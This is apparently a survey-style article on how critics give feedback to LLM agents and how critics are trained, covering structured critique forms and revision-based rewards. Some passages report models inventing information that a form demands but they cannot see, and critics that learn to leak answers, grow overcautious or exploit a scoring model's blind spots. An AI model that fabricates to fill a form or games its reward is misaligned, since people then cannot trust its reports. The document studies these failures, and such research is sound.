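| Multi-hop questions, GPT-5 (Dumitrescu and colleagues) | 66.8 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-5 (Dumitrescu and colleagues) | 36.1 | not tested | 71.1 |

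The first row gives the median accuracy of the programs the optimizer wrote, and the others give test scores for the optimized prompts. In the first three rows, summaries or feedback did about as well as scores alone, or slightly worse. The optimizers did much better with traces available in three of the four rows.

The exception is GPT-5 on multi-hop questions. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had already learned how to approach this public benchmark and could write a good prompt without information about what had gone wrong. On the scheduling task, which came from a company's own workflows, GPT-5 with scores alone produced a prompt that did worse than the original, which had scored 51.4. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by controlling the optimizer's prior knowledge. Their full condition also restored the inputs, so the traces may not account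 for all of the improvement.

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) reports a much smaller effect, which prior knowledge may also explain. Replacing traces with scores lowered the system's average result only from 0.611 to 0.604. The optimizer had guidance written for each kind of task, including common mistakes and strategies to try, so it probably had less to learn from the traces.

An optimizer also benefits from knowing what it has already tried. *EMHO* (2026) optimizes the software around agents that act in physical or simulated environments. It scored 76.7 with both the traces and the history of earlier revisions, but 66.7 when the researchers hid the history and kept the traces. A critic that sees all of one run but none of the earlier revisions may recommend a repair that has already failed.

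More detail can do harm when the same examples are used both to guide repairs and to measure them. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore let their optimizer read full trajectories for its training examples but showed it only the overall accuracy on a separate validation set. If it had seen the details of the validation runs, it could have written a prompt that worked on those examples but failed on others.

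## Requiring critiques to name a place, a fault and its evidence

A critic that has read the whole bridge log can still reply "Insufficient evidence." A developer can prevent this by replacing the free reply with a form. For the bridge answer, a complete form might contain the following.

| Field | Entry | What the critic must see to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge's chief engineer died in 1949 | The execution record, or the opening year (1931 + 18 = 1949) |
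| Evidence the agent used | The second search result, a biography of a mining engineer | The execution record |
| Fault | The biography never mentions the bridge | The text of the page |
| Missing evidence | A source that connects the person who died to the Harwick Bridge | The question |
| Next action | Open the first search result and check that it mentions the bridge | The search results |

A critic that sees only the answer "18 years" can fill in very little of this. It would have to enter the whole answer as the claim and "any source at all" as the missing evidence. If it also saw the question, it could list the two dates the answer needs and ask for a source for each. But it would still have to leave the evidence used and the fault blank, or make them up.

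### Locations and alternatives

The fields don't all help the generator equally. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared them in small text games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it and reported the first command the game did not allow. In one game, the model planned to open a chest that was already open. The basic error message gave only the position of the bad command. Fuller reports also quoted the command and listed up to 12 commands that would have worked at that point, including one that took the required object out of the chest.

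| Report after a failed plan | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Games won, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Nearly all the gain came from the alternatives. Labelled fields did no better than prose, which fits the weak results for constraint labels in Kumar and colleagues' repair loops. Extra attempts didn't make up for missing information. With the basic message, Qwen won four of a subset of 15 games, whether it had four, six or eight attempts at each.

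The list of alternatives reveals part of the solution, and a program can write it only because the program has access to the exact state of the game. Few critics of research reports could list every valid next step. In the bridge case, though, the search results are a short list of this kind, with one biography the agent tried and one it did not.

An early system, *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023), used a similar form without listing alternatives. The researchers trained a small critic to read a maths problem and the generator's equation, then report the type of error and, where possible, its position. For tasks about moral choices, the critic could also add a hint. A template turned these details into a sentence such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect." To make training examples, the researchers altered correct equations, so they knew what was wrong with each one and where.

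A small generator trained to use this feedback wrote the correct equation for 47.2% of problems, compared with 34.1% for the same model without a critic and 66.0% with a perfect critic. The trained critic raised GPT-3.5's final-answer accuracy from 67.1% to 70.6%, compared with 67.6% using SELF-REFINE's free-form feedback.

However, the generator had learned to rely on its critic. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the perfect critic's reports with random ones, the generator did worse than with the trained critic, and replacing more than half seriously harmed its performance. Correct reports sometimes failed too, because they were ambiguous. For example, "The operator is incorrect" rules out one operator but does not show which of the others is correct.

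### A reason and a suggestion

CriticGen adds the correction that those reports left out. Du and colleagues trained two models for it. The first reads a question and an answer and writes an average of 8.4 criteria specific to that answer. The second takes one criterion at a time and writes a score from 0 to 5, a reason for the score, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. For example, the reason might be that the solution ignores a condition, and the suggested edit would name the step to insert and where to put it.

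Human raters found these criteria more relevant than a fixed list of nine (3.97 against 3.33 on a five-point scale) and slightly more complete. But GPT-5 wrote the training material for both models. The questions came from five collections of reasoning problems, and the answers came from models of varying ability. The researchers removed near-duplicates and examples where Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with GPT-5's score, which left about 52,000 sets of criteria and 1.2 million examples of evaluation and rewriting.

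GPT-5 also judged the results, scoring each answer before and after rewriting under the same criterion. By its scores, CriticGen improved 73.17% of answers, left 20.11% unchanged and made 6.72% worse. Qwen2.5 7B, the untrained model that this version started from, improved 69.49%. Ministral 3 14B, also untrained, improved 73.79%, and the untrained Qwen2.5 32B made fewer answers worse than CriticGen did. The 73.17% figure is therefore weak evidence that the training helped. It also doesn't show whether an edit that satisfied one criterion made the answer worse under another.

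A comparison of different output forms, all on the same 4-billion-parameter model, is more informative:

| What the model wrote | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and rewrite | 73.5% |
| No reason | 60.5% |
| No suggestion | 61.6% |
| Rewrite only | 62.4% |

Neither field alone was better than a bare rewrite, but the two together added 11 percentage points. The critic in this system also does the rewriting, so the fields may help by making the model work out the edit before rewriting. The comparison doesn't show that a separate generator would benefit as much from reading them.

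### Linking each claim to its evidence

In deep search, where an agent follows a chain of documents, the generator can fill in part of the form itself. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) describes EvidenceLoop, a workflow that gives every retrieved item an identifier. An agent that proposes an answer must break it into single claims and attach an identifier to each. A verifier then checks that each source supports its claim, that the claims together support the answer, and that the answer addresses the question. If a check fails, the agent receives specific feedback and can continue searching.

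The identifiers give the verifier the relevant part of the execution record without the rest of the log. In the bridge case, it would receive the claim about 1949 and the page the agent relied on. If the agent wrote "The bridge's chief engineer died in 1949", the verifier should object, because the page never mentions a bridge. If the agent instead wrote "Anna Lindqvist died in 1949", the page would support the claim, and the verifier would have to notice that the name refers to two different people in the argument.

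The verifier in *PANINI-DR* (2026) accepts an answer only if the evidence both supports it and distinguishes it from plausible alternatives, for example by showing that a date belongs to the right person. Otherwise, the verifier reports the missing support or the ambiguity, and the agent can search again.

In *Argus* (2026), each critique is a new search query. The system keeps a graph whose links mark evidence as supporting or contradicting a claim. A coordinating agent looks for weakly supported claims, unresolved contradictions and unaddressed parts of the question, then writes a query for each gap.

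*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) returns a certificate that lists the checks it ran, the sources of its evidence and the points it could not resolve. The list of unresolved points serves the same purpose as Sauron's marker for missing evidence.

It is unclear how much the links themselves contribute, because EvidenceLoop also runs three agents in parallel over three rounds. With the full workflow, DeepSeek-R1 answered 25% of 200 questions correctly, up from 20%, and a measure of how well it used evidence it already had rose from 15.6% to 23.8%. It didn't get better at declining to answer when evidence was lacking.

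### Missing, conflicting and weak evidence

"Insufficient evidence" can mean that a fact is missing, that sources disagree or that the sources are poor, and each calls for a different response. Pu (2026), in *BeliefRAG*, has a verifier report these conditions separately. After each search, it reads the question and the passages and gives four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **support**, how strongly the passages back a complete answer
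- **conflict**, the strongest contradiction among them
- **gap**, the share of the required facts that nothing yet supports
- **uncertainty**, how unsure a careful reader would remain

It also lists passages to discard. Other parts of the system turn this report into an action, such as searching again, rewording the query, removing passages or answering.

The separate conflict score seems useful, since it crossed the threshold for action in 72% of cases where the researcher had planted misleading evidence, compared with 8% of ordinary questions. The other scores overlap a good deal because a missing fact usually raises both the gap and uncertainty scores.

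Diagnosing weak passages helped only when the system then searched for replacements. On three sets of multi-hop questions, the full system reached 68.0% accuracy. When it discarded weak passages without searching again, accuracy fell to 63.0%, the same as with no correction step. Each set had only 100 questions.

The numbers indicate the kind of problem but not the missing fact. In one run, the question was which English group a drummer signed by the label Private Music had belonged to. The verifier reported a gap of about 0.7 and flagged four of the five passages. A separate model call then had to read the remaining passage, find the name Ringo Starr and write a query about him. The search found nothing useful and the gap was still about 0.6, but the system answered "The Beatles", apparently from the model's memory. Many different faulty outputs could have a gap of 0.7, so the number alone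 is still a generic critique.

### Critics that know the right solution

Sometimes the evaluator has information the generator lacks. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) studied this reverse asymmetry in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, using logic puzzles and competition mathematics. They took a model's wrong solutions and gave the evaluator, often another copy of the same model, a correct reference solution.

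The evaluator used the reference in two ways. When scoring, it read the wrong solution with the reference in its context, and the researchers measured how much the reference changed its prediction of each next token. Some training methods use these changes to decide which parts of a solution to discourage. When writing a critique, the evaluator listed each error as a short verbatim quote followed by a reason. The researchers then replaced the reference in the scoring model's context with the critique and repeated the measurement.

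The table shows how much more the predictions of one model, Olmo 3 32B, changed just after the first error than after sound sentences. The differences are measured in units of the normal variation within a solution, and zero means the model did not react to the error.

| In the scoring model's context | Logic puzzles | Easier mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
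| Its own critique, written with the reference | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2's critique, written with the reference | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

None of the values in the first row is clearly different from zero. Maniparambil and colleagues explain that finding an error requires the model to compare two texts until it finds a discrepancy, and scoring does not require this. An evaluator can therefore have the decisive information and still return almost nothing useful about the fault if the developer asks only for a score.

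Asking for a critique doesn't guarantee a good one. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a known error in 57–67% of the wrong solutions from Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model. Qwen3 1.7B did so in 18–21% of its own wrong solutions. Olmo 3 32B did so in only 8–21% of its own, although they were much longer. Other LLMs had labelled these errors, but a smaller test with human labels gave a similar contrast between references and critiques.

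The researchers also removed parts of GPT-5.2's critiques. When only the quotes were left, the scoring model still responded in the right place, but less strongly against the faulty reasoning. When only the reasons were left, it responded less precisely. This is some of the best evidence for asking a critic to give both a place and a fault.

The researchers tested whether critiques helped Olmo repair its wrong solutions. They cut each solution at the first sentence that Olmo's own critique had flagged, added the critique's comment on that sentence and let the model continue. On 19 problems that Olmo had failed in eight earlier attempts, 9.3% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3% in a control that restarted from a fixed point with only a prompt to correct the reasoning. The better restarting point may explain part of the difference.

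These critics could also reveal the answer. In one example, Qwen's critique of its own solution gave the correct value as 1, not 0. A generator that then writes 1 may have copied the answer without repairing its reasoning.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) limits what the evaluator can pass on. A judge reads the question, the answer and a rubric that the generator never sees, then picks up to three codes from a fixed list. One code, for example, stands for supporting important claims with an explanation or evidence. A second call receives the codes but not the rubric, and writes the feedback. The developer has deliberately made the diagnosis generic to reduce the risk of leaking the rubric's contents, so what reaches the second call is hardly more specific than "insufficient evidence", even though the judge has more detailed information.

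### Fields that invite invention

A form can't supply information that the critic lacks, and it may hide that the information is missing. In the earlier example with four possible causes, a critic without the trajectory could make a general complaint. If the form requires a cause, the critic has to guess. However high the penalty for a mistake, its best guess is that the cause was the wrong biography, and that guess is false 60% of the time.

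*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested how models behave when a form requires information they cannot see. The models read a social media post that showed 12,400 likes but none of the replies, and had to describe how people had reacted. The table gives the share of responses that invented a reaction.

| Model | Free text | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form without that option |
|---|---|---|---|
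| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost always answered honestly unless the form gave it no honest option. Haiku avoided inventing reactions by refusing to fill in the form, which would break software that expects a completed form. The option to report insufficient evidence worked well for GPT-5.5 and Opus, but the smaller models mostly did not use it. Sonnet and most of the small models also invented reactions in free text, so the form was not the only cause of the inventions.

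The type of field mattered too. In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that had no transcript. It chose a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 cases, but where the form asked for a quotation in free text, it wrote that none was available.

Usman did not test critics, but requiring a step number is similar to requiring a choice from the fixed list of moods, because neither lets the model express doubt. A critic that sees only "18 years" and must say which step went wrong will probably name one.

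Weak critics fill in critique forms badly even when they can see the evidence. On one logic puzzle, Qwen3 1.7B listed five "errors" in its own solution but noted beside each that the statement was correct. On a mathematics problem, it quoted a line from its own instructions as a mistake in the solution. It had been told that the answer was wrong and asked to list every plausible location of the error.

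A program can catch some of this by searching for each quotation in the text. It would find 95–98% of GPT-5.2's quotations in the solutions, but only 64–77% of Qwen's. It can also check that an evidence identifier exists and that the critic had access to the item. These checks stop a critic from citing something it never saw, but they don't show that the complaint is right, since the mining engineer's page is a real page. Requiring citations also slightly reduced false complaints in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

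The form should also let the critic write "cannot tell" in any field and name what it would need to see. A critic that sees only the question and the answer "18 years" could enter the answer as the claim, "cannot tell" as the fault, and sources for the two dates as the missing evidence. For the next action, it could ask the agent to list the source page for each date and check that the page about the engineer mentions the bridge. The agent would then reopen the mining engineer's biography and find that it doesn't mention the bridge.

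## Training critics on whether the revision improves

A form can require a critic to name a fault, but can't ensure that it names the right one. Training might, depending on what it rewards. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding only correct verdicts can make a judge's reasons vaguer. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem after fine-tuning a critic of written maths solutions on about 10,000 critiques that had reached the right verdict. On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but revising with its feedback raised the share of problems the generator solved only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critiques often located an error, then made a vague suggestion or repeated what the problem required.

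Other methods reward the critic for what the generator achieves with its feedback.

### A reward based on the revision

Let *y* be the first answer, *y*′ the revision that follows the critique *c*, and *R* a score for answers. The simplest reward of this kind is

*r*(*c*) = *R*(*y*′) − *R*(*y*)

If *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a critique's reward is 1 when the generator corrects a wrong answer, −1 when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

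No term in the formula measures specificity, so the reward penalises generic feedback only if generic feedback leads to worse revisions. Common training methods compare several critiques of the same answer and make the critic more likely to write critiques like those with above-average rewards. In an invented example, a critic writes three critiques of the bridge answer, and two generators each revise the answer ten times after each critique.

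| Critique | Weaker generator, right revisions | Reward minus average | Stronger generator, right revisions | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Insufficient evidence" | 2 of 10 | −0.17 | 8 of 10 | +0.10 |
| "You misread the date of death" | 1 of 10 | −0.27 | 5 of 10 | −0.20 |
| "This biography never mentions the bridge, so open the other result" | 8 of 10 | +0.43 | 8 of 10 | +0.10 |

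If a critic is rewarded when the revision improves, training it with the weaker generator would discourage generic critiques, because that generator needs the diagnosis to improve its answer. The stronger generator rechecks its sources after any complaint that doesn't mislead it, so "Insufficient evidence" earns the critic as much reward as the correct diagnosis.

*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm. It gives no reward for feedback that produces no observable improvement, and presents this as a way to prevent generic feedback. This prevents generic feedback only when such feedback doesn't help, and broad advice sometimes helps. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics only on high-level critiques written by a stronger model, and these critics raised six coding agents' resolution rates on software problems by 5.6–16.0%.

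### Keeping the verdict accurate

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on the difference reward alone and found that it became too cautious. The critic received a school maths problem and the generator's written solution. With the trained critic, the generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but corrected few additional wrong answers, because the critic mostly encouraged it to keep its answers. One likely reason is that the generator was already right about two-thirds of the time, and approving an answer can never earn the critic a negative reward.

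The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for a repair, 0.2 for keeping a right answer and 0 for a wrong revision. This critic had the opposite fault and pushed the generator to change right answers too. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

They first trained the critic on verdicts, then added a reward for correct revisions while keeping the verdict reward. With a 3-billion-parameter generator, accuracy on competition maths rose from 36.9% without a critic to 48.6% with this one. A critic trained by an earlier method, whose reinforcement learning used only revision outcomes, reached 46.1%.

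RefCritic uses a similar pair of rewards, and its critic also receives the problem and the written solution. The first reward is 1 for a correct verdict. The second applies only when the solution is wrong and the critic labels it wrong. The generator then writes eight revisions, and the reward is the share that are correct. Since the original solution scored zero, this share equals the average improvement.

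| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B after one round of revision. The verdict reward accounts for most of the gain, and the revision reward adds only 1.3 to 2.1 points. With a stronger generator, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 49.1% to 56.3%, but adding the revision reward did not improve accuracy on the other two sets.

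The success of the verdict reward seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that a critic of maths solutions has to check the steps to reach a reliable verdict. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500. It scored an F1 of 68.0 on a test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model, although the training included no labels for individual steps.

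### Would a second attempt have done as well?

A revision may be better only because the generator tried again, but the difference reward still credits the critique. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* measured how much a second attempt achieves by itself on writing tasks. Its critic sees only the task and the answer. Qwen3 8B revised the same first drafts, which averaged 72.33 points, after each of four kinds of feedback.

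| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every text | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain in the last row would have come without any critique. The generic critique added almost nothing to the gain from the bare request, so in this setting a revision-based reward would penalise it.

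An obvious correction is to subtract the score of a revision made without a critique, rather than the first answer's score. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, explain why this changes less than one might expect. Their critic, Caddie, reads everything an agent has done so far, advises it during the run, and is rewarded for the agent's eventual success. In the idealised case, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the critique affects only the noise in training, not its average direction. When training compares critiques of the same state, the result the agent would have achieved alone is the same for all of them and cancels out.

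A single revision can make a critique look useful by luck. For example, the bridge agent might happen to open the right biography just after reading "Insufficient evidence". Polezhaev and colleagues tried averaging five continuations per critique instead of using one. Final performance was similar, which suggests that luck mostly evened out over a long training run.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests ECHO, a method that trains the critic and generator together. The critic sees an attempt's full trajectory and official score, and the generator then starts again with only the task and the critique. The tests include a control without critiques.

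For each task, the researchers compared eight attempts made after critiques with eight resamples made without them, using the same decoding budget. In a simulated online shop, critiques raised the average score by 5.4 to 7.5 points over the first attempt, depending on the stage of training, while resampling raised it by 0.2 to 0.8. In simulated science experiments, critiques raised the average by 2.8 to 3.8 points and resampling by 0.3 to 0.4.

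This is good evidence that the critiques helped, but resampling is a weak control because new attempts by the same model should score about the same on average as the first. The comparison also doesn't show whether a generic warning, or the score alone, would have produced part of the gain.

### Advice the generator can follow

A critique can be accurate and still ask for more than the generator can do. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* therefore rewards a critic for its effect on a particular generator, which the paper calls the actor. A judge model reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. The judge assesses whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether the targeted aspect improved, then gives a score from 1 to 10.

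The critic trained on this score produced the 2.78-point gain in the table above. Training the same model on whether the revision was better overall gave 2.11 points, and training it on the quality of the critique alone gave 1.90. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters gave 1.49. The overall-improvement reward was at a disadvantage, however, because it could take only three values (worse, equal or better), and with four critiques in a group, many would have tied.

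Two untrained critics' reviews of the same martial-arts story show the problem this reward addresses. The story was supposed to use calligraphy in its plot and themes. An 8B critic asked for contained changes, such as adding a rival and giving the mentor a larger role. A 32B critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the 32B critique higher, at 9.00 against 8.33, but the generator, Qwen3 8B, adopted only isolated parts of the redesign. It scored 3.50 for adherence to the 32B critique and 8.75 for adherence to the 8B critique.

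The researchers chose this case to illustrate the mismatch. Over 1,000 tasks, feedback from the 32B critic lowered this generator's adherence by only 0.22 points on a ten-point scale. Its revisions still improved by 0.09 points more, which suggests that a generator can benefit from ambitious advice even when it follows only part of it.

The reward also depends on the judge's inputs, which in this study include no source documents, even though some of the tasks are research reports. In another of the paper's examples, the critic's feedback was to name recent studies, and the generator added citations that were only weakly grounded. A judge without the sources might score that as an improvement. There is no sign that this caused widespread errors, since the trained generator's reports contradicted slightly fewer reference points than the original model's did.

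### When the generator changes

A critic trained for one generator can become outdated as that generator learns. The clearest evidence is an experiment with Caddie on multi-hop questions, where the agent searched a supplied set of passages. The original generator answered 21.6% of the questions alone and 46.9% with its critic. Polezhaev and colleagues then trained the generator until it reached 49.7% alone. The old critic raised this by only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved generator raised it to 63.6%. When the agent searched Wikipedia instead, the old critic did slightly better than the new one, which had never trained in that setting.

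ECHO avoids a fixed critic by updating both models after every batch. The critic's reward is

*r* = ln[(1 − *s*<sub>0</sub> + 0.1) / (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1)]

where *s*<sub>0</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> are the scores before and after the critique, on a scale from 0 to 1. An improvement from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05. The aim is to keep the critic looking for small faults in nearly correct work. Since all eight critiques in a group address the same attempt, *s*<sub>0</sub> cancels when training compares them. What remains is a greater weight on differences near the top of the scale.

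As the generator improved, its typical failures changed and the critiques became more detailed. In the online shop, another model classified 13% of critiques as fine-grained early in training and 42% late, even though the prompt told the critic to give one or two high-level suggestions and leave out details of the run. Revision-based training can therefore produce more detailed critiques when the generator's remaining mistakes require them.

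| Training of Qwen3 4B | Online shop | Household tasks | Science experiments | Deep search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| With a critic that keeps learning | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

Training with a frozen critic worked worse than training without one on two of the four tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to outdated feedback, but the frozen critic seems to have had no training, so it may have been poor from the start. The Caddie experiment is a better test of drift because it compares two trained critics.

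Matching the critic to the generator also matters when the generator stays fixed. The study of writing critics compared three critics, each trained for a different generator, by using their critiques to produce training data for Qwen3 8B. The critic trained for Qwen3 8B raised that model's score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for a 4B model and 2.29 for the one for a 3B model. Alternating between critic and generator training over three rounds added another 0.76 points with the same total number of training examples.

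In joint training, if the scoring model has a blind spot, the critic can learn to recommend changes that exploit it while the generator learns to make them.

### Critics that give away the answer

A reward based on the revision doesn't distinguish a hint from a solution. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on step-by-step maths, the critics began to supply solutions after a few hundred training steps. Whenever the critic can solve the problem, this is the best strategy under the reward, because a correct solution that the generator always copies earns the maximum of 1, while a hint leaves some chance of failure. The critic then becomes a second solver, and its training no longer shows that it can guide a generator through problems the critic can't solve.

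A critic can still give away the answer on tasks that require searches, though this is harder because it may not have the answer yet. In one Caddie example, a search agent had already found a paper's title, and the trained critic told it to submit exactly that title. An untrained critic in the same situation sent the agent on another, pointless search. Giving the answer was useful there, but it is little evidence of whether the critic could have diagnosed a faulty search.

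For their first stage of training, Tang and colleagues filtered out critiques that risked revealing the solution. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions, and its reward includes a penalty when the rewritten question makes the correct answer much more predictable to a judge model. A critic could receive a similar penalty, but the threshold would be hard to set. "The answer is 27" is clearly a leak, but "Lindqvist died in 1958" is a legitimate correction that also leaves the bridge agent with only a subtraction to do.

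### Can training make up for hidden information?

The critics in these studies had very different views of the generator's work.

| Method | What the critic sees |
|---|---|
| Actor-conditioned critics | Task and answer |
| RefCritic and Critique-RL | Problem and written solution, including its reasoning |
| Caddie | Task and trajectory so far |
| ECHO | Task, full trajectory and official score |

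None of the studies trained the same critic with and without the trajectory, and the tasks differ too much to compare across rows. The results do show that training can greatly improve how a critic uses the information it receives. With the same information about the same agent, Caddie's underlying model raised accuracy on the multi-hop questions from 21.6% to 23.3% before training and to 46.9% after it.

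Training can teach a critic which mistakes are common, but not what happened in a run the critic cannot see. A critic that relied on this knowledge would be wrong about unusual runs, and wrong more often once the generator's behavior changed.

When no single cause dominates, a revision-based reward may lead a blind critic to give better general advice. In the "18 years" example, the wrong biography is one of four possible causes and has a probability of 0.4. Suppose naming the true cause leads to a repair 80% of the time and naming a false one never does. Suppose also a short checklist (find a source for each date, confirm that it concerns the bridge's engineer, redo the subtraction) leads to a repair half the time, whatever the cause. If the blind critic always named the wrong biography, 32% of the answers would be repaired, compared with 50% if it gave the checklist, so training would favour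 the checklist. If a critic could read the trajectory and identify the cause 90% of the time, naming that cause would lead to a repair for 72% of the answers.
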